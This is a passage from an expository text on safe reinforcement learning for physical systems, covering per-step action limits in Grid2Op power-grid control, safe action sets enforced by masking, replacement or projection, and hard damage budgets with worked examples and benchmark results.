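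Patients may also impose limits of their own. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues in which 33 adults with type 1 diabetes used a dose calculator that adapted to them and, in a separate period, an ordinary one. They accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's meal doses and 93.5% of the ordinary one's, and they reduced the adaptive calculator's recommended doses by more. Time in range improved by 0.1 percentage points with the adaptive calculator and 1.9 with the ordinary one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The adaptive calculator caused no safety problems, but because patients often cut its doses, the trial is weak evidence of how safe or effective the full doses would have been.

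## One substation at a time: controlling a power grid

The insulin agent had a daily cap. In simulated power grids, a common limit applies to each five-minute step. The agent may rearrange only one substation per step, but it may do so at every step for a week or a month. This rule is standard in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Their simulator, Grid2Op, cancels any action that breaks the rule, so the agents always comply, but many of them still black out the grid.

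### Rerouting power with switches

A transmission grid consists of substations joined by high-voltage lines. Each line can carry only so much power before it overheats. If it stays overloaded for too long, automatic protection disconnects it, and its power shifts to other lines. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, estimate the new flow on line $\ell$ after the loss of line $e$ with a standard approximation:

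$$f_\ell^{\text{new}} = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\, f_e .$$

Here $f_\ell$ and $f_e$ are the flows before the loss, and $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of the lost flow that moves to line $\ell$. Suppose the lost line carried 100 megawatts, and 60% of that moves to a line that carries 70 and can take 120. The second line now carries 130, so it soon disconnects too. Its 130 megawatts then move to other lines, and a chain of such failures can end in a blackout.

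The agent can prevent this by changing the connections inside a substation. Each line, generator and consumer there connects to one of two metal bars, called busbars. Moving some of them to the second busbar splits the substation in two electrically and sends power along different routes. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, describes this as almost free because it only requires remote switching. Changing the output of power plants also relieves lines but is expensive.

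An episode ends early if any consumer loses power. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) lists three other ways to fail: disconnecting a generator, cutting off part of the grid, and reaching a state for which the power-flow calculation has no solution. Maintenance also takes lines out of service, and in harder versions a simulated opponent disconnects them without warning.

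### The rules for each step

According to Grid2Op's *Parameters*, the agent may by default change at most one substation and connect or disconnect at most one line per step. Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game* adds that it may do both in the same step.

A waiting time can also apply to each substation and line separately. It is off by default, but competitions often set it to three steps. With that setting, an agent that changes a substation at 12:00 can't change it again at 12:05, 12:10 or 12:15, but can at 12:20. It may change other substations in the meantime.

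If an action breaks any of these rules, the simulator replaces the whole action with doing nothing. An agent that tries to change two substations therefore changes neither and loses five minutes. The documentation describes another easy mistake. Rearranging a substation can reconnect a line as a side effect, and if that line is still in its waiting time, the simulator cancels the entire change.

Grid2Op can also apply the limit separately to each area of a large grid. In the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, the grid has three regions, so an agent may change up to three substations and three lines per step.

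### How much the limit reduces the choice

Suppose a grid has $n$ substations with $m$ possible configurations each. An agent that could set them all at once would have $m^n$ choices. If it may change only one, it can leave everything alone, or pick one of $n$ substations and one of its $m-1$ other configurations:

$$1 + n(m-1) \approx nm .$$

With 14 substations and 10 configurations each, this cuts 100 trillion choices to 127.

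Real substations vary in size. A substation with $d$ connected elements has $2^{d-1}$ configurations, since swapping the two busbars changes nothing. That is 64 configurations for seven elements and 65,536 for seventeen. The one-substation limit doesn't reduce this number, because moving all seventeen elements at once still counts as changing one substation.

The largest substations therefore dominate the total. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides a 118-substation grid into eleven zones with 73,323 switching actions in total, of which 65,706 are in a single zone of five substations. If the agent could combine one action in that zone with one outside it, it would have about 500 million more choices. Even with the limit, the leading teams in the 2020 competition thought the list of actions was too long and cut it to at most 1,000.

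### Reasons for the limit

Grid2Op's introduction says that a real operator would not act on more than one or two substations at once, probably because people can't concentrate on many things at the same time. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot et al., 2021), a review of the 2020 competition, gives equipment wear as the reason. Fabrizio et al. (2025) are more concerned that simultaneous changes may interact unpredictably (*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*).

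The limit serves the first and third of these purposes better than it prevents wear. One change per step still allows 2,016 changes a week, and with a three-step waiting time the same substation could change 504 times. The top three agents of 2020 made far fewer, each making between 173 and 299 substation changes over 24 week-long scenarios, or about 12 a week at most. The limit therefore mattered mainly in emergencies, when an agent might otherwise have made several changes at once.

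A limit of one substation per step also doesn't keep the grid close to its normal layout, since an agent can rearrange twenty substations in twenty steps. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), many switching actions can greatly reduce the need to change power-plant output, but they leave the grid in less secure states than the normal, well-understood one. Controlling that risk would take a limit on how many changes are in force at once.

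### Handling a fault one change at a time

Suppose losing one line overloads another, and relieving the overload requires changes at two substations. The agent makes the first change, waits five minutes and makes the second, while the overload continues. By default, the simulator disconnects a line after about ten minutes of overload. That is enough time for two changes, but a sequence of four or five works only if the early changes already reduce the overload. In the 2026 challenge, a line loaded above 200% of its capacity disconnects immediately.

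The grid also has to keep running in the layout between the two changes. If the first change makes matters worse until the second is made, an agent that judges each change by its immediate effect will reject the first.

Agents do learn such sequences. In *PowRL* (2022), the most frequent responses to critical attacks changed three to five substations one after another. Baidu's agent, which won the 2020 competition, once made 20 changes in four hours after the grid lost a major line, some in combinations of three to five. Marot and colleagues consider some of these sequences superhuman, because human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three. The same agent then failed after another attack that they think a human could probably have handled.

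The competition scored agents from $-100$ for an immediate blackout to 100, with 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing and 80 for completing the scenario. Baidu's agent averaged 59.26 in the track with an opponent, and the runner-up, from Huawei, averaged 46.89. In nine of this track's 24 weeks, no top agent lasted to the end. Marot and colleagues later judged that switching alone could probably have completed four of these weeks, that three also needed changes to power-plant output, and that two were nearly impossible. They didn't examine whether two simultaneous changes would have helped.

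### One legal action can cause a blackout

Some grids have a line that is the only link between two parts. Disconnecting it is a single legal action, and it ends the episode at once.

Random switching shows how common harmful actions are. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), an agent that chose randomly from 209 actions on a 14-substation grid lasted 1.6 steps on average, or eight minutes. An agent trained with PPO, the policy-gradient method from the earlier cases, lasted 1,679 steps, or nearly six days. The simulator cancels illegal actions, so the random agent must have brought down the grid with legal ones. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, a 14-substation grid ran for about five days on average when the agent did nothing.

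Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that a sensible policy, one that only reconnects lines, did worse than doing nothing. It completed 92 of 764 week-long scenarios, compared with 152 for doing nothing. Part of the reason is a quirk of the challenge, in which the opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of its target lines is already disconnected. Reconnecting lines therefore led to 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 when the agent did nothing. This result is weak evidence against reconnecting lines on a real grid, but it shows that an agent can stay within the limit and still do worse than one that never acts.

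### Survival on larger grids

Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning algorithms in *RL2Grid* with one substation change per step. The survival rate is the share of a month during which the grid stays in operation. These are the averages for PPO, which chose from 50 preselected actions:

| Grid | PPO alone | Acts only when a line is near its limit | Also restores the original layout |
|---|---|---|---|
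| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In the third column, the agent acts only when some line is above 95% of its capacity. In the last, a fixed rule also returns substations to their original layout during quiet periods, one per step. As with the forecast mask for air conditioning, a rule about when to act made a large difference, raising survival on the smallest grid from 0.07 to 0.86 for another algorithm, DQN. On the larger grids, though, no algorithm that controlled switching kept the grid running for even a third of the month. Training time may explain some of this, since each run was limited to 48 hours.

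The rule about when to act doesn't always help. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, three agents shared the 14-substation grid, and the rule cut their survival during training from about 84% to 20%. The researchers suggest that the agents got too few chances to practise coordinated changes.

Penalties for bad outcomes did worse still. In the same benchmark's tests, a single PPO agent survived 38% of the time, but only 1% when given an adjustable penalty for overloads, compared with 18% for doing nothing. In *RL2Grid*, the penalized agents even overloaded lines more severely than the others, perhaps because the penalty made the task too hard to learn.

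Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, combined learning with a search through possible future actions, in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, and recommend adding a few rules from grid operation and a simple reward for survival.

### Simulating an action before taking it

Grid2Op also lets an agent test an action on a forecast of the next step before carrying it out. The forecast can be wrong, as *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) notes, and it doesn't include surprise outages. The top ten teams in both tracks of the 2020 competition all used the forecast anyway. One team came second in the track without an opponent by simulating a fixed list of 200 switching actions, with no learning. It scored 49.32, and the winner scored 51.06.

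For each candidate action, the controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulates ten minutes in which it takes the action and then does nothing. It ranks the candidates mainly by how heavily loaded they leave the lines, and rules out any that end the episode if another option doesn't. Then it tries adding the best action from each of the other regions, and keeps each addition only if it improves the simulated result. The controller completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test of the 2026 challenge, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

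OptimCVXPY, a published program that adjusts power plants, renewable output and batteries, completed only 70 of the 764 local scenarios on its own, fewer than doing nothing. The full controller uses the same program but simulates its proposals first, and it completed 706. Without OptimCVXPY, the controller completed 631, so the program's proposals were useful once the controller could reject the bad ones.

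The check can miss dangers that appear after ten minutes. Adding a second simulation, which looks 40 minutes ahead when lines are already overloaded, raised completions from 688 to 706.

The controller also takes advantage of the opponent's quirk by keeping one line disconnected in each region. This cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completions from 679 to 706. Each disconnection is within the limit. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker able to choose another target might instead exploit the lost spare capacity.

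### Would a looser limit prevent more blackouts?

No published study seems to have varied the per-step limit on its own and counted the blackouts. The experiment would be easy to set up, since the limit is a single number in Grid2Op's settings. The documentation gives an example that allows four substations per step.

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, came closest to testing the limit's effect. They removed the one-substation limit on a grid of five substations and let the agent set every connection at once. Their best set-up learned to complete all 20 week-long scenarios, 18 of which it had trained on, while an agent that did nothing completed three. But they compared ways of describing the grid to the agent, so their results don't show what the limit would have changed.

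Other evidence is indirect. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, the three agents could act at the same step and survived 79% of the time in testing, about twice as long as the single agent. They also learned with a different algorithm, which could explain the gap. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023), the agents that survived for the shortest time during line outages also made the fewest changes. Outages may require more switching, or these agents may have had less time to switch anything.

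A looser limit can't make the best possible agent do worse, because that agent can still change one substation at a time, but a trained agent might do worse because it would have hundreds of millions more actions to learn about. Comparing trained agents would therefore mix the effect of the limit with the difficulty of learning. Testing a controller that searches by simulation would separate the two better, because researchers could run it with one, two or three changes per step without retraining it.

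## Masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions in physical control

The grid controller that simulated each action before taking it looked at most 40 minutes ahead, so it could miss dangers that appeared later. For simpler physical systems, engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by allowing an action only if they can prove that a fallback, such as full braking, would still keep the system safe afterwards. This restriction depends on the system's current state and, unlike a cap, limits which states the system can reach.

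### The safe action set

Suppose a cart is moving at 4 m/s towards a wall 9.5 metres away. Once a second, the agent chooses an acceleration $a$ between $-4$ and $4$ m/s², where negative values mean braking. The fallback is to brake at 4 m/s² until the cart stops.

If the agent chooses 3, the cart doesn't hit the wall within the next second. It covers 5.5 metres and reaches 7 metres per second. But it then needs $7^2/8 \approx 6.1$ metres to stop and has only 4, so it will crash whatever the agent does next. A check that looked only one second ahead would miss this. The designer therefore adds the braking distance to the distance covered in the next second:

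$$\Bigl(4 + \frac{a}{2}\Bigr) + \frac{(4+a)^2}{8} \le 9.5 .$$

This holds for every acceleration up to 2, so the safe action set is the range from $-4$ to $2$.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define such sets in general. Write $\mathcal{S}_\varphi$ for the states from which some verified sequence of actions keeps the system safe. An action is provably safe if it can only lead to states in this set, even under the worst disturbance the designer allows for, such as a gust of wind:

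$$\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) = \{\, a : s' \in \mathcal{S}_\varphi \ \text{ for every possible next state } s' \,\} .$$

The proof that the system stays safe uses induction, like the one for budgets. The system starts in $\mathcal{S}_\varphi$, where at least one safe action exists. Every safe action leads to a state in $\mathcal{S}_\varphi$, so the agent never runs out of safe actions. Calculating exactly which actions are safe is often too hard, so the check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

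### Three ways to enforce the set

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose the cart's agent can pick $-4$, $-2$, $0$, $2$ or $4$, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The mask removes the 4 and rescales the remaining probabilities, as it did with the air conditioning, so the probability of choosing 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

When the range of actions is continuous, unsafe actions can't be removed one by one. Krasowski and colleagues instead shrink the whole range until it is safe, keeping the same centre. For the cart, the range from $-4$ to $4$ becomes $-2$ to $2$, so a choice of 3 becomes 1.5. A choice of $-4$ becomes $-2$, so the agent can no longer brake fully, even though full braking is safe. In a state where only full braking is safe, this method would fail because no safe range is centred on zero.

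With replacement, the agent can propose any action, and the software replaces any action that fails the safety check with a safe one. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 3 m/s², the software can either draw a random value between $-4$ and $2$ m/s², which averages $-1$ m/s², or use the fallback and brake at 4 m/s².

Projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposal, so 3 becomes 2. This changes the agent's choice as little as possible, but it leaves the cart with no safety margin. After a second at 2 m/s², the cart is moving at 6 m/s and has 4.5 metres left, which is exactly its braking distance, so full braking is the only safe action. If the software had replaced the 3 with $-1$, the cart would be moving at 3 m/s with 6 metres left, and the agent could choose any acceleration up to about 1.3 m/s².

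Krasowski and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments, where a few projections in a row could leave the agent with very few safe actions. Small rounding errors also sometimes made the projection impossible to compute, so a projection filter needs a fallback too.

### A comparison on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright. In the other, it keeps a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone moves only in a vertical plane. For each task, they computed one set of safe states and used it for every method to make the comparison fair. They used five learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC from the earlier cases, and trained each combination ten times.

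No protected agent violated the safety conditions during or after training. The unprotected agents were still violating them during training after their performance had levelled off.

On the pendulum, most methods ended up with nearly the same reward. The drone showed larger differences. These are the average rewards after training for the three algorithms with continuous actions, where values closer to zero are better (TD3 is an algorithm that learns a single best action for each state):

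| Method | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | −0.39 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Replacement by the fallback | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

Averaged over all five algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward during training than projection or masking. It also changed the agent's actions less often. With SAC, for example, it changed 5% of the trained agent's actions, while projection changed 52%. This may be because random replacement makes the agent try actions throughout the safe set, whereas projection repeatedly moves its actions to the edge of the set.

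But the ranking varied by algorithm. Masking was the best method with TD3, at −0.16, but with PPO it scored −0.43, worse than the methods in the table. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement, partly because it is simple to build, and masking for agents that choose from a short list of actions.

All the protected agents in the table did far better than the unprotected ones, but this task favours protection. The safe states surround the hovering point, so a filter that keeps the drone safe also keeps it close to its goal. A delivery drone that has to fly past obstacles might lose reward by staying safe.

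### A penalty on top of the filter

When the filter changes an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from. Krasowski and colleagues compared four options: the agent's own proposal, the action the software executed, both, or the proposal with a penalty subtracted from the reward. With both replacement and projection, learning from the proposal with a penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions. When PPO chose from a list of actions and the software used projection, the penalty cut the share of changed actions from 46% to 2% and raised the average reward from −0.34 to −0.24.

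PPO worked badly when it learned from the action the drone executed rather than the one the agent proposed. With random replacement, the filter had to change 82% of the trained agent's actions, compared with 2% when the agent learned from its own proposals. PPO assumes that the actions it learns from came from its current policy, but a random replacement may be very unlikely under that policy.

The penalty matters much less for safety here than in LICRA, where it was the only thing that stopped the agent from exceeding its cap. Here the filter keeps the system safe whatever the penalty is. The penalty only trains the agent to propose actions that the filter won't have to change, so choosing it badly worsens performance but doesn't make the system unsafe.

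Penalizing an agent each time a safety filter intervenes can greatly reduce its performance. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated robot to reach buttons while avoiding obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the filter intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to put avoiding interventions ahead of its task and did much worse at the task.

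Reducing interventions is still worthwhile because emergency stops strain the hardware and are unpleasant for people nearby. Thumm and colleagues check each entire action in advance. If it might trigger an emergency stop partway through, the software looks for a gentler alternative, either by trying random actions or by aiming for a nearby point that the robot can safely reach. This made emergency stops much rarer without a penalty that needed tuning.

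### Why projection makes learning harder

Projection turns many proposals into the same action. If the cart's agent proposes 3 or 4, the software executes 2 either way, and the agent earns the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Suppose the best acceleration is 1 and the agent currently proposes 3. Lowering the proposal to 2.9 changes neither the executed action nor the reward, so the agent gets no signal that it should go lower.

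How much this hurts depends on where the designer puts the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent sends its proposal and sees only the result. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each action is. This critic must learn from experience that all proposals above 2 are equally good. Once it has, its estimates are flat in that region, and the agent can no longer use them to work out which way to adjust its proposals.

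Alternatively, the filter can be the last step of the policy itself. The cart's policy then outputs $\min(a, 2)$, and the training program computes the derivative of this output with respect to $a$. Above 2, the derivative is zero, so the agent gets no learning signal from it. When an action has several parts, such as the thrusts of two rotors, the agent loses only the part of the signal perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, though it loses more at a corner.

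Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. The training updates are also identical for algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only how good each state is. Placement does matter for algorithms like TD3, which always propose the same action in the same state. A slightly inaccurate critic may still give the agent a useful training signal if the filter is part of the environment, but that signal is always lost if the filter is part of the policy.

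Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 on a pendulum, a drone and a navigation task in which an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. The table gives average returns, where closer to zero is better:

| Task | Filter in environment | The same, with penalty | Filter in policy | The same, with extra training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
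| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |

Without any remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on the two harder tasks.

The penalty in these tests was proportional to the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action. In the cart example, the penalty would be one unit for proposing 3 and four units for proposing 4, so the two proposals would again give different rewards. When the filter is in the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the signal, because the signal is lost inside the filter. Markgraf and colleagues therefore put the distance directly into the training objective, or trained a second critic to predict future penalties from the unfiltered proposals. With the better of the two remedies, the filter in the policy did at least as well as the filter in the environment, but training took two to ten times as much computation.

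These comparisons somewhat favor the remedies, because the table shows the best of four penalty weights for each and results varied widely between runs. A poorly chosen weight could make results much worse. On the navigation task, another algorithm's return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 with the largest one. The filter's interventions also rose from 57 to 100 per episode, although the penalty was meant to reduce them.

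### Cutting off the unsafe part of the distribution

Agents with continuous actions often draw them from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, cut off the part of the curve that lies outside the safe set and scale up the rest:

$$f_{\text{safe}}(a) = \frac{f(a)}{Z} \ \text{ if } a \text{ is safe, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

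Here $f$ is the original curve and $Z$ is the probability of the safe set under $f$. Truncation is masking for continuous actions, and it works wherever the safe range is centred. Suppose the cart's agent uses a curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Half of the curve lies above the safe limit of 2, so $Z = 0.5$, and truncation doubles the probability of every range of values below 2. Projection would instead execute exactly 2 half the time.

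Earlier work truncated the curve when choosing actions but ignored $Z$ when learning from them, because $Z$ is hard to calculate for complicated safe sets. Ignoring $Z$ can move the curve's mean in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent controlling the cart chooses 1.5 and the result is better than expected, so it should make 1.5 more likely. The original curve has its mean at 2, so an update that ignores $Z$ lowers the mean towards 1.5. But 1.5 is above the average action under the *truncated* curve, which is only about 1.2, so the agent should raise the mean instead.

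When the safe set is a simple range for each part of the action, Stolz and colleagues calculate $Z$ exactly. For other shapes, they approximate the set with a box. They tested this with PPO and SAC on navigation in two and three dimensions and on a drone. On both navigation tasks, agents that ignored $Z$ learned little or nothing. The best corrected versions did well in two dimensions and less well in three. The drone results were more mixed, and in one case with PPO, ignoring $Z$ worked slightly better than the approximations.

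Drawing a safe action can also take a long time if very little of the curve lies inside the safe set. The software therefore makes up to 100 attempts and then switches to a slower method with a more predictable running time. The experiments compare versions of truncation only with each other, so it remains unclear whether truncation works better than replacement or projection.

### What the guarantee rests on

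The proof for the cart assumes that its brakes can deliver 4 m/s². If worn brakes deliver only 3 m/s², a cart that has just accelerated at 2 m/s² hits the wall at 3 m/s, even though the filter allowed every action. The designer can allow for this by assuming 3 m/s² in the proof, which lowers the highest safe acceleration from 2 m/s² to about 1.4 m/s². The model can be simpler than the real system, but it has to cover everything the real system might do. The more uncertainty the model covers, the fewer actions the filter allows. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious filter could leave a self-driving car standing at the side of the road forever.

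The system also has to start in a safe state. A cart moving at 4 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop, so if it starts 1.5 metres from the wall, no action is safe. The filter also relies on measurements of the system's state, so the sensors must be accurate to within known limits.

Finally, the check has to run before every action, even after training. Many trained agents still relied on it. In the drone test, projection changed 47% of the actions of a trained PPO agent with continuous actions. The calculation must also finish before each action is due, which gets harder as systems grow. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one standard way of computing safe states is impractical for systems with more than four state variables, although other methods scale better.

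The safety filter that Thumm and colleagues built for robots shows how to meet these conditions. The robot starts at rest. At every time step, the software works out where the robot and all obstacles could be if the robot took one more step as planned and then made an emergency stop. If no collision is possible, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check, so it always has a plan to follow. "Safe" has a limited meaning here, though, because designers often count a robot at rest as safe even if a person then walks into it, which no filter on the robot's actions could prevent.

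A count limit doesn't depend on the brakes, the sensors or the starting position, and it takes almost no computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the cart won't hit the wall. It also relies on the agent always being allowed to do nothing, and a moving cart will eventually crash if the agent does nothing. If a designer capped the number of times the cart could brake, the agent could reach the cap and lose the one action that keeps the cart safe.

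## Budgets that count damage instead of actions

The safe action sets in the previous section rule out every violation, but sometimes a few are acceptable. A warehouse robot that bumps into a shelf once a month may still be worth running, as long as it never does so twenty times. A damage budget caps the number of harmful events. In the garden, it could guarantee that watering never kills more than two plants in a summer, however often the controller waters. A cap on actions can't guarantee this, but a damage budget takes more knowledge to enforce, because the software usually can't tell beforehand whether an action will do damage.

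### The smallest allowance that is enough

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, each step does either one unit of damage or none, and the total over a run must never exceed $\Delta$. The software tracks the remaining allowance $K$, which starts at $\Delta$ and falls by one with each unit of damage.

With a budget for actions, the software can block everything except the null action once the remaining budget is too low. That doesn't work for damage, because a robot already sliding towards a shelf may hit it whatever it does next. The designer therefore needs to know how much budget each action requires. The minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ is the smallest budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within the limit, provided it acts as carefully as possible afterwards.

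We can work this out from the next state, $s'$. Once there, the agent can pick the action with the lowest minimal budget, so it needs $\min_{a'} k_*(s',a')$. If the move to $s'$ might do damage, it needs one more unit. The agent doesn't control which next state it reaches, and the limit has to hold for certain, so the worst possible next state decides:

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \Bigl[\, \mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Bigr] .$$

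Here $\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way to $s'$, however unlikely, and 0 otherwise.

### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a robot has to reach a loading dock, where its run ends. It starts on dry floor and can take either a shortcut or a longer route that is always safe. The shortcut leads to the dock nine times out of ten and to a wet patch otherwise. Reaching either place this way does no damage.

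On the wet patch, the robot can drive slowly, which takes ten minutes and always gets it to the dock, but it hits a shelf one time in twenty. A fast attempt takes one minute. Half the time the robot reaches the dock without damage; otherwise it hits a shelf and is still on the wet patch.

To find the minimal budgets, start with zero everywhere and apply the recursion until nothing changes:

| State and action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
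|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, long way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry floor, shortcut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wet patch, slow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wet patch, fast | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The shortcut does no damage itself, but it needs an allowance of 1 because it may lead to the wet patch, where even slow driving can end in a collision. Driving fast needs 2, one for the shelf the robot may hit now and one for a possible collision while driving slowly afterwards. The paper proves that this procedure always finds the minimal budgets. The procedure has to start from zero because adding 1 to every value, including the dock's, also solves the same equation.

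### Which actions the agent may take

The agent may take an action only if $k_*(s,a) \le K$. With no allowance, the robot has to take the long way. With one unit, it may take the shortcut but must drive slowly if it lands on the wet patch. With two units, it may also try driving fast, but if it hits a shelf, it has one unit left and must slow down.

This rule never leaves the agent without a permitted action. If an action does $d$ units of damage and leads to $s'$, then

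$$K - d \;\ge\; k_*(s,a) - d \;\ge\; \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') ,$$

so the new allowance still covers at least one action in $s'$. With $\Delta = 0$, the rule permits only actions that can never lead to unavoidable damage, like the safe action sets for the cart.

Requiring certainty can make the rule very strict. A robot that takes the shortcut and drives slowly hits a shelf in only one run in 200, yet a budget of zero forbids the shortcut, and would still forbid it if the chance were one in a billion. If a slow drive could, very rarely, end in a collision that leaves the robot on the wet patch, no finite budget would allow the shortcut, because the robot could collide any number of times in a row. In a real warehouse almost anything has some tiny chance of going wrong, so the designer has to decide which events to treat as impossible, and the guarantee can fail if one of them happens.

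### What the designer must know

The recursion uses only a list of which transitions are possible and which can do damage. It doesn't need their probabilities, so it takes far less data than finding the best policy. Suppose the designer can try every action in every state, and each possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the list is complete with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

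$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2\,|\mathcal{S}|^2\,|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

tries of each action in each state. For the robot, $\mu$ is 0.05, so 164 tries are enough for 99% confidence. If the rarest outcome had a probability of one in 10,000, the designer would need about 82,000. The limit then holds in every run only if the list is in fact complete.

The tries also do damage. In the example, 164 slow drives and 164 fast attempts would cause about 90 collisions, so the designer would want to run these tries in a simulator, which would have to include every way of hitting a shelf.

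### The comparison with an average limit

The paper's experiments again use the agent that can go left for reward or right to stop. In the second version, going left does damage only 60% of the time. With a hard limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left until it reaches the limit and then stops. It always earns at least 5, and $5/0.6 \approx 8.3$ on average.

The paper compares this with a policy that ignores past damage and limits only the average damage. With that limit set to 5, the policy goes left with probability 0.89 at each step. It also earns 8.3 on average, but it earns less than 5 in 43% of runs and does more than 5 units of damage in a third of them. The hard limit therefore doesn't reduce the average reward here, unlike in the two-day example. Every step to the left has the same reward and the same risk, so the agent loses nothing by using up its allowance early.

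Showing an agent its remaining allowance doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in which agents see through a camera, tested a version of the method by Sootla and colleagues, which combines this display with a penalty. Agents trained this way exceeded the cost threshold in several environments.

Damage also rarely comes in equal units. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, measures how much "health" the robot and the objects lose. It describes its budget as the most they may lose in an episode, but its formal objective limits only the expected loss. Unequal amounts make it difficult to compute the best policy under a hard budget, but McMahan and Zhu show that an efficient method exists if small overruns are allowed. When the largest possible damage isn't too great, their method finds a policy that earns at least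 as much reward as the best policy within the budget and never exceeds the budget by more than a chosen percentage. A designer who can't accept any overrun can plan with a slightly smaller budget.

### Learning the limits from recorded data

A ship's controller cannot safely practise near-collisions at sea, so *Beyond Hard Constraints* trains it on recorded voyages, using a method called budget-conditioned reachability. Its rule resembles the minimal-budget rule but uses averages instead of worst cases. From the data, the method estimates $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest average future cost the agent can achieve after taking action $a$. The agent may take the action if this estimate is at most its remaining budget $\delta$.

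If nothing is random, the average and the worst case are the same, and the limit holds in every run. (The total is discounted, so later costs count for less.) With random transitions, the agent may land in a state that needs more than it has left. The method then updates the budget like this:

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma} ,$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest average future cost from the new state. The agent gets whatever the new state requires, plus any slack it had before.

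Suppose the robot's budget is 0.01 and there is no discounting. The shortcut followed by slow driving does 0.005 units of damage on average, so the robot may take it. If it lands on the wet patch, where slow driving does 0.05 on average, its budget rises to 0.055. It then drives slowly and finishes with a budget of 0.005, whether or not it hit a shelf. The paper proves that the average stays within 0.01, but a single run can still do a full unit of damage.

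The proof also assumes that the estimates are correct and that the agent never takes an action outside the permitted set. In the tests, nothing blocked such actions. Training only encouraged the agent to stay close to recorded actions that the budget covered.

The method kept the average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks of a standard benchmark. On 16 of them, it earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit. But some individual results were well over the limit. On one navigation task, the cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10.

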